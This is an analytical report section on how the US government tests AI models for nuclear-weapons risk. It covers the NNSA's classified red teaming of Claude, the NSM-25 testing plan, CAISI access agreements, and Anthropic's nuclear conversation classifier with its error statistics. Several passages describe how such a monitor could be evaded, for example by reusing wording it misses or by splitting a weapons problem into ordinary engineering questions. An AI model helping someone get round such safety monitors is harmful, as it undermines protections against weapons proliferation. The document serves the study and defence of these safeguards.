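Biology is the nearest comparison. In February 2025 OpenAI judged that GPT-4.5 could help experts with planning. By August it was treating GPT-5's reasoning model as possibly able to help novices create biological weapons, though it said it had no definitive evidence. A year later GPT-6 Astra scored 56 percent on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, against an average of 22 percent for 36 virology experts. OpenAI still cautions that laboratory studies with real people could change its view of what such scores mean. Even so, a general-purpose model outperformed most specialists on hard questions in a dangerous field, so Khlaaf's objection has to depend on what is special about nuclear weapons. Weapon designers, unlike virologists, do not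 publish their work, so a model would have to work out much more of the answer itself.

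## How a model is tested in a classified setting

Testing how much of a weapon designer's knowledge a model can work out requires someone who has that knowledge and a place where the questions and answers can be secret. In a classified evaluation, people with security clearances question the model on approved computers, using secret questions, answers or threat information. The best-known example is the NNSA's testing of Claude.

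### The Claude pilot

Anthropic disclosed the arrangement in November 2024 through Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April and had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run through February 2025. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024, but in an August 2025 blog post it gives April 2024. The formal agreement may have come before the testing.

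The testers could not use Claude's website, because a question containing Restricted Data would have gone to a company server, where people without clearances might have read it. The model had to run where the classified information was kept. Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Axios does not say exactly which computers the testers used, but the most likely place is the Top Secret cloud that AWS runs for US agencies, which has no connection to the public internet. A model can run there because it does not need to contact its developer to answer a question. The isolation suits both parties, since the company cannot see the questions and the testers can use the model without necessarily getting a copy of its weights.

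NNSA staff then did the red teaming themselves. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) attributes this to the unusual sensitivity of nuclear weapons information. Anthropic contributed its experience of finding and reducing risks in other weapons fields, which the NNSA adapted. In biology, Anthropic has outside experts talk to the model for two or three days, try different scenarios, and look for the points where its advice would fail. The experts then write a detailed report on whether releasing the model would meaningfully increase the risk. A nuclear session may be similar, but Anthropic's public accounts don't describe one.

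The classified setting largely solves the grading problem. The "no comment" policy still lets a cleared physicist mark Claude's answers right or wrong in front of colleagues with the same clearance. In the earlier 20-question example, the physicist could grade the remaining 8 answers. But the marked test would itself be classified, since it would show which of the model's statements were true.

The NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", according to the Opus 4 system card. After about a year of red teaming, the agency also gave the company a list of warning signs at a classification level Anthropic's staff could see, which they used to build a filter for nuclear conversations.

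Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the only tested models named in these accounts. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could do their own testing. Anthropic states in the Opus 4 card that it runs no nuclear tests of its own and does not publish the NNSA's results. The card's short section on nuclear risk doesn't indicate whether the NNSA had tested either of the card's two models. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists evaluations of chemical and biological risks but none of nuclear or radiological risks.

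The pilot also had a commercial side. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. A week before Anthropic announced the nuclear tests, it started a separate venture with AWS and the software company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. The chance to sell Claude on secret networks probably helped the testers, because it gave Anthropic more reason to get the model running there.

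### The design in NSM-25

The fullest public plan for such testing came about six months after the Claude tests began. On October 24, 2024, President Joe Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which remained in force until June 2026. He gave DOE, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop" rapid, systematic testing of models for nuclear and radiological risk. The deadline fell in late February 2025, when the Claude pilot was due to end. Biden gave the National Security Agency a firmer order, to "develop" classified tests for hacking in the same period.

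Biden asked DOE for facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests. Unclassified tests are easier to staff, and the company can see the results. They also provide a baseline for the classified results. Suppose two models each score 90 percent on unclassified questions, but one scores 20 percent on classified questions and the other 70. Only the classified test shows that the second model can also supply a good deal of information that isn't in the open literature, which it either worked out or picked up from leaks.

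The classified tests were to use both Restricted Data and secret information about threats. Testers can use Restricted Data to check whether an answer is correct. Threat information, such as what a particular group has tried and where it got stuck, can help them judge whether the answer would make any difference. Correct advice could provide much more uplift on the step holding up a weapons program than on one the program finished years ago. A weapons scientist with access to design secrets does not automatically have access to intelligence about foreign programs, so a test could easily use one kind of information without the other.

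Biden also ordered automated evaluations, in which software gives each new model the same questions or tasks and scores the results. This is fast and lets testers compare successive models. He wanted the tests updated regularly, and Anthropic's experience in biology shows why. By the time it tested Opus 4, one of its virology tests was no longer informative because even an older Claude model beat the human experts. On some computational biology tasks, models got high scores by finding or remembering published results instead of doing the analysis. This should be less of a problem with secret nuclear questions, since they should not be in the training data. But a fixed set of questions covers only what its writers thought of, and an automatic grader may reject a correct solution that uses an unfamiliar method.

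The plan also included an interface for human red teamers, because people can adapt as they go. A physicist who gets a half-right answer can ask about the missing half. If the interface is only a text box, the testers may be examining a weaker system than the one the public uses, which can search the web and run software. For its biology tests, Anthropic gives Claude search tools for questions about knowledge and specialist software for longer tasks. Web search would not work on a network cut off from the internet. The NNSA could copy a library of open literature onto its own network, but somebody would have to build it and keep it current.

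Drawing out a model's best work, which researchers call elicitation, can fail even when testers have the right tools. On automated biology tests, Anthropic reads Claude's failures, writes new prompts to address them, and tries again. In a classified nuclear test, the engineers who know Claude best need clearances to read the failures, and the weapons scientists who can read them may not know how to fix them.

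A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. On one set of biology questions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considers the average more realistic because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is sensible for a novice, but a government with its own physicists and laboratories might be able to pick out the right answer, so the higher figure could be more realistic for a state weapons program.

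#### Moving and modifying the model

Before testing can begin, the testers need a copy of the model. Biden told DOE to establish the technical and legal means for moving the government's own models, open-weight models, and companies' proprietary models to its facilities. Open-weight models are the simplest to obtain because anyone can download their weights, so testers can carry them onto the classified network without asking the developer. For a proprietary model, the developer and the government have to agree on who may use the weights, whether testers may alter them, and when testers must delete them. Engineers then have to protect the weights in transit and get the model running on whatever chips the classified facility has.

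If getting a model onto a classified system takes too long, the testers end up examining an outdated model. AWS made an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally available in its Top Secret cloud in January 2025, about three months after Anthropic had released it to the public, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the next month. The NNSA may have received its copies sooner through the pilot, but the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been public for nearly five months when Axios reported that the NNSA was testing it. The pilot's first subject, Claude 3 Sonnet, was also weaker than the larger Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in April 2024. Tests on a released model can still lead to better safeguards, but they come too late to inform the decision to release it.

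NSM-25 required DOE to be able to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model "at an appropriate classification level". The 30 days began only once the model was in the right setting, so time spent on negotiation and installation did not count. Agencies then had another 30 days to share their results with the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which was to pass serious findings on to the developer. If installation took ten weeks and each agency used all its time, the institute would receive the results more than four months after the company offered the model.

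A month is enough for a set of automated questions and some red teaming, but it may be too short to measure uplift directly. In Anthropic's biological version, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, against 63 percent for those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. A nuclear version would need novices to write the plans and cleared experts to grade them. The novices could perhaps work on ordinary computers and hand their plans to the NNSA, but a plan that got something right might itself be Restricted Data.

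DOE also had to test models largely unmodified and, "as appropriate", after fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller set of examples) or other changes that might improve their performance. Tests of the unmodified model show roughly what an ordinary user can get from it. Tests after fine-tuning, which can also remove a model's refusals, show what someone who stole the weights might get, or what anyone might get if the model is open-weight.

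Testers need both versions because modification can make a model worse. On one virology task, the finished Claude 4 models outperformed "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safeguards. The choice of training examples also affects what a test measures. If the NNSA fine-tuned a model on Restricted Data, a high score would partly reflect what the government had just taught it. A terrorist group could not train a model this way, though a country with an existing weapons program might have secret data of its own.

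All this work needs people who understand both weapons and AI, or at least pairs of cleared specialists who can work together. In NSM-25, Biden acknowledged a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government" and told agencies to use faster clearance procedures where appropriate. An AI engineer waiting for a clearance can work on the unclassified tests, but companies can already run those themselves.

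The findings were to go to the president at least once a year, with a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting and a statement on how good the tests were. The possible corrections included conditions to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, so the White House evidently thought a commercial model might expose nuclear secrets.

### What has been built

Parts of this system exist. NNSA staff have red teamed Claude in a classified environment, and at least one company has found a way to deliver proprietary models and get some guidance back. Most of this was under way before Biden signed the memorandum.

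Public sources show that the automated nuclear tests, the tests of fine-tuned models, the transfer of open-weight models and the 30-day evaluations were ordered, but not whether they were carried out. The NNSA may have carried out some or all of these orders in secret. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), issued the day after the memorandum, repeats the instructions to lead nuclear testing and provide facilities but does not announce a completed system. In March 2025, Anthropic still described more frequent testing with automated evaluation as a goal for its work in general.

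It is also unclear how much Restricted Data the Claude testers used. Anthropic has called their environment top secret, classified and secure, but a system approved for top secret material is not necessarily approved for Restricted Data, which has its own access rules. In June 2026 the NNSA announced a cloud, built with AWS, for Restricted Data classified at the secret level, and described it as the first with "enterprise authorization" for such data (NNSA, 2026). The Claude testers may have had a narrower authorization or kept their answer key on a separate system. The new cloud could presumably host tests of commercial models, but the NNSA listed its uses as engineering, simulation, data analysis and AI for scientific research.

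The Claude testing may not have continued. Early in 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that an NNSA spokesperson had responded that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. The spokesperson did not say whether testing a model for danger counted as using it.

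### Access through CAISI

Other developers have given the government access to their models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Under NSM-25, the institute led voluntary unclassified testing, while DOE led on nuclear risk. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

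The agreements let the government evaluate models before release, assess them again afterward, and do other research. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Without such a version, testers may learn only that a model refuses to answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* likewise concludes from the company's experience that deeper access makes government red teaming more effective. NIST does not say which developers provide these versions or whether testers may fine-tune them.

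NIST also says that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the three companies' models will be tested in such environments, but NIST's wording sounds more like permission than a commitment. Either way, the agreements mean that the government does not have to negotiate classified access from scratch for each new model it wants to test.

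Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of DOE's national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also joined, according to PNNL (2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. They are supposed to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming in areas that include radiological and nuclear security.

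CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST does not say whether any of the evaluations covered nuclear risk. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the separate voluntary tests the White House finalized that August measure hacking ability.

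TRAINS could still help the NNSA get access to models from companies other than Anthropic. If a weapons laboratory wanted to examine a new Google model, for example, its scientists could request it through the taskforce and might get a version without safeguards. They would need to install it on a system approved for Restricted Data before asking it the classified questions.

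## Turning secret findings into a filter a company can run

Anthropic can learn roughly how serious the risk is from the NNSA's high-level guidance, but its engineers can't easily build a safeguard using classified test results they aren't allowed to read. In August 2025 the company and the agency announced a partial solution, an AI filter that labels a conversation as harmful or benign with respect to nuclear weapons. The filter is called a nuclear classifier, a name unrelated to government classification. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

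### How Anthropic and the NNSA built it

The filter is based on a list of nuclear risk indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic after its red teaming. These are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled but not classified, so engineers without clearances can work from it.

Such a list is awkward to write, because the most useful details would give away what matters in weapon design. The NNSA has not explained how it handled this, but the obvious solution is to be less specific. Suppose a process is in every textbook but one step is secret. An indicator that named the step would flag few innocent people but would point to the secret. Naming only the whole process would be safe, but the filter would then also flag students who ask about it. Writing the list so that people without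 clearances can read it therefore probably makes the filter somewhat less accurate.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into software, though the company doesn't explain exactly how in its account. Engineers can give a language model the list as instructions and ask it to judge each conversation, or train a model on labeled examples. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. Either kind of filter can produce a score, and the company then chooses how high the score must be to flag a conversation. A lower cutoff catches more conversations about weapons but also flags more harmless ones, such as homework questions.

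The NNSA and Anthropic tested the filter on synthetic prompts, which both could read without the NNSA revealing classified information or Anthropic sharing its users' data. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate test cases, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300, and that a company spokesperson said Anthropic generated them, rather than taking them from users, to protect privacy.

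Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched each prompt's correct label. Anthropic then revised the filter based on their comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle. The company found the engineering easier than working through the differences between a security agency and a private firm.

Checking whether questions are correctly labeled harmful or benign fits the secrecy rules better than grading a model's answers, because a cleared physicist who marks an answer correct has confirmed a fact about weapons. Agreeing that a question is worrying confirms much less, since many worrying questions rest on a misunderstanding. But if the NNSA changes a label from benign to harmful, Anthropic's staff still learn that an innocent-looking topic matters. The agency presumably held back any corrections that would have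 revealed too much.

Synthetic prompts also kept the NNSA from seeing how Claude's users talk about the subjects it knows are dangerous. Anthropic can see how users talk, but it can't tell whether the list leaves out anything important. If the list omits a secret technique, the test prompts probably omit it too, and the filter could score perfectly while missing every conversation about that technique. NNSA staff might notice the omission but not be free to mention it.

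### What the test figures support

In the test, the filter caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Anthropic found that the filter labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

All the errors were therefore harmful prompts that the filter labeled benign. It let through 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, or about one in 19. Axios at first reported the opposite, that the filter had mislabeled benign conversations as harmful, which would have annoyed users such as students and reactor engineers. It later corrected the story.

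Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but the published percentages allow an estimate. If the filter erred only on harmful prompts, then its 5.2 percent miss rate on those prompts, multiplied by their share of the test set (h), equals its overall error rate of 3.8 percent. That gives 0.052 × h = 0.038, so h is about 73 percent, though rounding in the published figures could put it between 71 and 75 percent. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 benign.

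A mostly harmful test set is a sensible way to measure how many weapons conversations a filter catches. With about 219 harmful examples, the true miss rate for prompts like these is probably between 3 and 9 percent. But the set had only 81 benign prompts. A filter that flagged 3.7 percent of benign conversations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 81, so by the usual statistical standard, Anthropic's perfect result can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to roughly 3.7 percent. (The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of error-free trials.) Anthropic took the result to suggest that the filter "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", which is a reasonable hope, but 81 prompts are too few to establish it.

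These ranges also hold only if the synthetic prompts resemble real conversations and Anthropic did not tune the filter on the prompts it used for the final score. The company describes repeated rounds of testing and revision but doesn't say whether the last round used new prompts. If that round reused earlier prompts, the figures probably overstate the filter's performance slightly.

### Why a small error rate matters

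Even a false-positive rate of 1 or 2 percent, which would be excellent for many purposes, could be a serious problem for this filter, because very few of the people who discuss nuclear subjects with a chatbot are trying to build a weapon.

Suppose users have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are harmful. At the detection rate in Anthropic's test, the filter catches about 95. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 99,900, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and a person reviewing the alarms finds one real case in every 12 or so. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic has not published how often its users have harmful nuclear conversations, but the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

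| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 3,700 | 2.5% |

Anthropic's test results are consistent with every row of this table. To show that the rate was below 0.1 percent, the company would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts with no errors.

The example also shows why the headline accuracy of 96 percent is not very informative. With a 1 percent false-positive rate, the filter labels 99 percent of conversations correctly even though most of its alarms are false. A useless filter that labeled every conversation benign would be 99.9 percent accurate. On Anthropic's test set, where most prompts were harmful, a filter that labeled everything harmful would have scored about 73 percent.

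Anthropic could narrow the range without writing more prompts by publishing the share of real nuclear conversations that the filter flags. Nearly all of these conversations are presumably benign, so that share is close to the filter's false-positive rate. If the filter flags 1 in 2,000 of them, its false-positive rate can't be much higher than 1 in 2,000. Publishing the share would reveal no weapons information and nothing about any particular user.

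### The filter on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the filter, the company was already running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Anthropic did not disclose that percentage, which matters as much as the detection rate. If the filter checked 10 percent of conversations and caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones among them, it would catch less than 10 percent of all harmful conversations.

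Partial coverage is more useful than this suggests, because nobody can get far with a weapons project in one conversation. If somebody has 30 harmful conversations and each has an independent 9.5 percent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 95 percent. But the chances may not be independent, because a person who finds wording that the filter misses will probably keep using it. Full coverage would not help much with that problem.

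A filter can also miss conversations because it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological safeguards. The nuclear filter is a separate system, and the gap concerned contractors, not the general public. Still, a detection rate measured on test prompts would not reveal that kind of failure.

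News reports differed on what happens to a conversation that the filter flags. According to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025), the tool can "block" concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". The example is wrong, since the filter is supposed to allow conversations about reactors. The word "block" is also doubtful, because Anthropic described the deployment as monitoring and flagging. Anthropic did write that the filter works in real time, which would make blocking possible.

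A false alarm disrupts users more when a filter blocks requests than when it only monitors them. Under monitoring, a false alarm takes up reviewers' time and some of the user's privacy, but the user still gets an answer, whereas a blocking filter stops a legitimate physicist in the middle of a problem. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of one of its most capable models, Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless requests because it wants a wide safety margin. The nuclear test, with some misses and no false alarms, looks more like the result of a cutoff that is cautious about flagging, though it's hard to be sure from so few benign prompts.

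#### Middle East news and hierarchical summarization

Real conversations were messier than the test prompts. Anthropic found that the filter wrongly flagged some conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only in discussing current events in the Middle East, presumably the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. People following such news ask about enrichment, warheads and how long a bomb would take to build, so their questions can resemble those of someone with harmful intentions.

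False alarms of this sort come in bursts. A war can multiply the number of curious people overnight without producing any more bomb-makers, so the alarms become least reliable when officials are most worried about nuclear weapons. In the 100,000-conversation example, if news coverage tripled the number of benign conversations and the filter still flagged 1 percent of them, there would be about 3,000 false alarms alongside the same 95 true ones. The ratio would be worse if the filter wrongly flagged news discussions more often than other benign conversations.

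Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that the people were discussing the news. A second step like this can make a weak alarm useful. If it cleared 95 percent of the false alarms in the original example and mistakenly cleared 5 percent of the true ones, about 50 false alarms and 90 true ones would remain. Most of what reached a human reviewer would then be real, but the whole system would miss 10 harmful conversations in 100 instead of 5. Anthropic has not published the second step's real error rates, so outsiders can't tell how close it comes to this.

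Nobody with a clearance seems to have taken part in these reviews. Anthropic determined that the conversations were benign, which is easy to judge for news discussions. A technical conversation would be much harder to judge if the dangerous part were one detail that the reviewers had no way of recognizing. Harmful conversations that the filter misses are even harder to count. In the test, Anthropic knew which prompts were harmful because somebody had labeled them, but nobody labels real users' conversations in advance.

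#### The internal red team

Anthropic's best evidence that the filter catches real attempts came from its own red teamers, who were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts. The filter flagged those prompts. The red teamers didn't know that the company had deployed it, so they hadn't chosen the prompts to make it look good.

But the red teamers had no reason to disguise nuclear prompts from a filter they didn't know about, while someone seriously trying to build a weapon might assume there was one. The company also didn't say how many prompts the red teamers tried or how many the filter missed. The episode shows that the filter was switched on and could recognize openly alarming requests outside the original test set. A better test would be to pay people to get past it, as Anthropic does through a bug bounty program for its chemical and biological safeguards.

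### Suspicion and capability

The filter measures whether a conversation looks concerning. An evaluation measures whether the model can help, which requires somebody to judge the model's answers.

Anthropic's chemical and biological testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, is a good example. Experts worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered crucial insights that few specialists could. The experts separately rated how feasible each scenario was. According to Anthropic, the biology experts gave a median uplift score of 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

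A nuclear conversation could trigger the filter and still score 0 on that scale, for example if somebody asks for a bomb design and Claude refuses or repeats what an encyclopedia says. In a more worrying case, a skilled person might break a weapons problem into ordinary-looking engineering tasks and get excellent help with each one, in conversations that contain none of the indicators. An evaluation might reveal that the model can give this help, but the filter would not flag those conversations.

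The number of alarms is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous Claude is. It could rise because of a war or a popular film about physicists, and fall because fewer people are trying to misuse Claude or because those who try have become more careful. Anthropic also can't use alarms from public conversations to decide whether to release a model, because those conversations only begin after release.

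The filter has one practical advantage over an evaluation because a company can use it without knowing how capable its model is. If a classified test arrives late, or the government doesn't share the results, the company can still watch for people who seem to want a weapon. This advantage matters more for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, since a company can run its own biological evaluations.

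### Is it security theater?

Heidy Khlaaf criticizes the filter and doubts that general-purpose models will develop nuclear capability. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as "both a magic trick and security theater". She thinks a language model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

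The argument is strong because a safeguard against something that was never going to happen will have a perfect record, and the company will get credit for it. Anthropic has published no example of Claude giving anyone useful help with a nuclear weapon, and the NNSA's findings are secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the risk indicators are based on what Claude did during red teaming or on what weapons scientists feared a later model might do.

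But Claude may have had access to secrets, because its training data could include leaks. Even without secrets, a model can provide uplift by combining public facts, as Morland did.

It is harder to judge how far a model can reason beyond its training data. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning. But testers who assessed it on biological and chemical weapons found that it rarely came up with new ideas, sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these mistakes, so a weapons program with few experienced designers would catch fewer. On this evidence, Khlaaf is right to doubt that a model can replace a designer today. Still, because a model saves experts time in one weapons field, it is hard to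 call preparing for another pointless.

Anthropic defends the filter by arguing that an AI system that is too permissive could inadvertently help bad actors, while one that is too cautious might refuse ordinary nuclear engineering coursework. A filter that can distinguish dangerous conversations from harmless ones lets the company be strict with a few and relaxed about the rest. This is a decent answer to the criticism that the filter is security theater, since security theater usually inconveniences everybody, but it doesn't establish that the danger is real.

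The main evidence of the NNSA's reasons is what it did. Its staff had classified information that outsiders lack, questioned Claude for a year, and then thought it worthwhile to write the indicators and check hundreds of labels. This is some evidence against Khlaaf's view, but not much, because an agency whose job is to prevent nuclear terrorism will and should take easy precautions even against unlikely dangers.

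The filter's scope may be a bigger weakness than its premise. Anthropic describes the NNSA's indicators as signs of weapons development, but the experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops worried most about theft and sabotage. Someone planning a theft might ask about guards, transport paperwork and building layouts without mentioning physics, so a filter built from a list of weapons topics could easily miss the conversation. It might also miss radiological threats, since questions about a hospital's radioactive source may look nothing like questions about a bomb. The indicators may cover some of these topics, but Anthropic reported test results only for nuclear weapons queries.

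People whose conversations the filter flags might also be reported to the government. Anthropic kept user data away from the NNSA during testing, but its misuse investigators share intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company has not explained when a nuclear alarm would lead to such a report. If only one alarm in 12 is real, as in the earlier example, reporting every alarm without someone checking it first would mean wrongly reporting 11 people for each real case.

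### Adoption and later results

Anthropic wanted other developers to copy the filter. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

A company that already filters conversations about biological weapons may well find the software easy to build, but it would also need the NNSA's help. Anthropic described its work as a blueprint for developers to use "in partnership with NNSA", and another company would want the agency to share the indicators and check the company's labels. The company would also have to choose its own cutoff and test the filter on conversations with its own users, who might talk about nuclear subjects quite differently from Claude's users. The filter would help least with open-weight models, because people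 can run them without it.

No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the filter. In its January 2026 research update, five months after the launch, the Frontier Model Forum linked to Anthropic's work as an example of a possible safeguard but named no company that had adopted it.

Companies may have adopted the filter quietly. The Frontier Model Forum says on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that it releases material from this work only after careful expert review, because publications about AI and nuclear threats could themselves be hazardous. Companies have a reasonable motive for silence, since a list of those with filters would also help a would-be bomb-maker find chatbots without them. But without disclosure, customers and regulators can't tell which companies have a filter.

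The figures from August 2025 seem to be the only ones Anthropic has published for the filter, although it has released several generations of Claude since then. The safety framework that Anthropic introduced in December 2025 under California's frontier AI law covers nuclear and radiological threats. But the summary in the Fable 5.1 system card compares false positives across models for the cyber filters and not for the nuclear one.

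The September 2026 misuse report provides only weak evidence. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents cases in seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons development but not nuclear weapons. The filter may have found no serious nuclear attempts in that period, but Anthropic included only the most notable and novel cases and might have good reasons to keep a nuclear case out of a public report.

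The filter will also need maintenance. Users change how they talk, new models may help with problems that old ones could not, and the NNSA may learn of threats that its original list does not cover. Anthropic can adjust the cutoff and retrain the software alone. But it needs the NNSA to identify new indicators for the list, and it is unclear whether the agency still does so after the president's order to stop using Anthropic's technology.

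## Who is assigned to do the testing in the United States

The NNSA may no longer have orders to test any company's models. For nineteen months it had a presidential instruction to test AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. President Trump rescinded that instruction in June 2026, and no public order since then appears to assign the testing to anyone. Two bills in Congress would make the testing a legal duty, but neither has passed.

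### NSM-25 and the AI Action Plan

In NSM-25, Biden divided the testing of commercial models among several agencies. He made the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the developers' main contact in the government and told it to lead unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. He excluded nuclear risk from the institute's assignment, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE", acting mainly through the NNSA. He gave classified tests for hacking to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

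The exclusion also covered unclassified nuclear tests. The institute was still responsible for passing serious findings on to developers, so a company would officially hear about an alarming nuclear result from an agency that had not run the test and might have few people cleared to read the details.

For biological and chemical weapons, Biden asked only for a plan for classified testing within 210 days and a DOE pilot project within 270 days. The government therefore gave priority to classified tests for nuclear and radiological risk, which companies find hardest to test. That priority seems right.

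All these orders bound only agencies, so a developer could have refused to send the NNSA a model without breaking any rule. DOE had to be ready if a company agreed, finish a first evaluation by late April 2025, and send the president its first annual assessment by late July.

Biden issued NSM-25 to carry out an executive order of October 2023. Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, but he left the memorandum in force for another sixteen months.

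The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, calls for keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks of this kind, such as cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons. It recommends that CAISI lead the evaluations together with developers and agencies that have the relevant expertise.

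The AI Action Plan conflicted on paper with NSM-25, under which DOE led on nuclear risk, but the two could fit together in practice if CAISI arranged access to the models and the NNSA did the nuclear work, much as the TRAINS taskforce allows. The plan only makes recommendations, so it could not amend a presidential memorandum. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency actions that followed.

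### NSPM-11

The orders that followed did little for nuclear testing. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not contain the word "nuclear".

To explain the change, the White House's *Fact Sheet* says that NSM-25 was outdated, burdened the government's adoption of AI with "ideological mandates", and made the government depend on single vendors. None of these reasons concerns nuclear testing. The nuclear assignment may have disappeared only because it was in the same document as policies the administration disliked.

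Trump's NSPM-11 is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work, and much of the memorandum concerns whether such systems are reliable, secure and controllable. A model could pass every such test and still explain weapons physics to a terrorist. Biden had kept testing for that danger separate from testing for government use, and had left each agency to judge the models it wanted to buy.

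The Secretary of Energy still has several jobs under NSPM-11. He helps plan secure computing facilities, including an "AI test range", and works on applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science. He and other officials must also form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red teaming, which comes closest to the old assignment, but their stated purpose is to protect American AI from threats such as malicious distillation, in which somebody trains a copy on another model's answers. A weapons laboratory might use such a partnership to ask for a model to test, though the public text doesn't direct it to do so.

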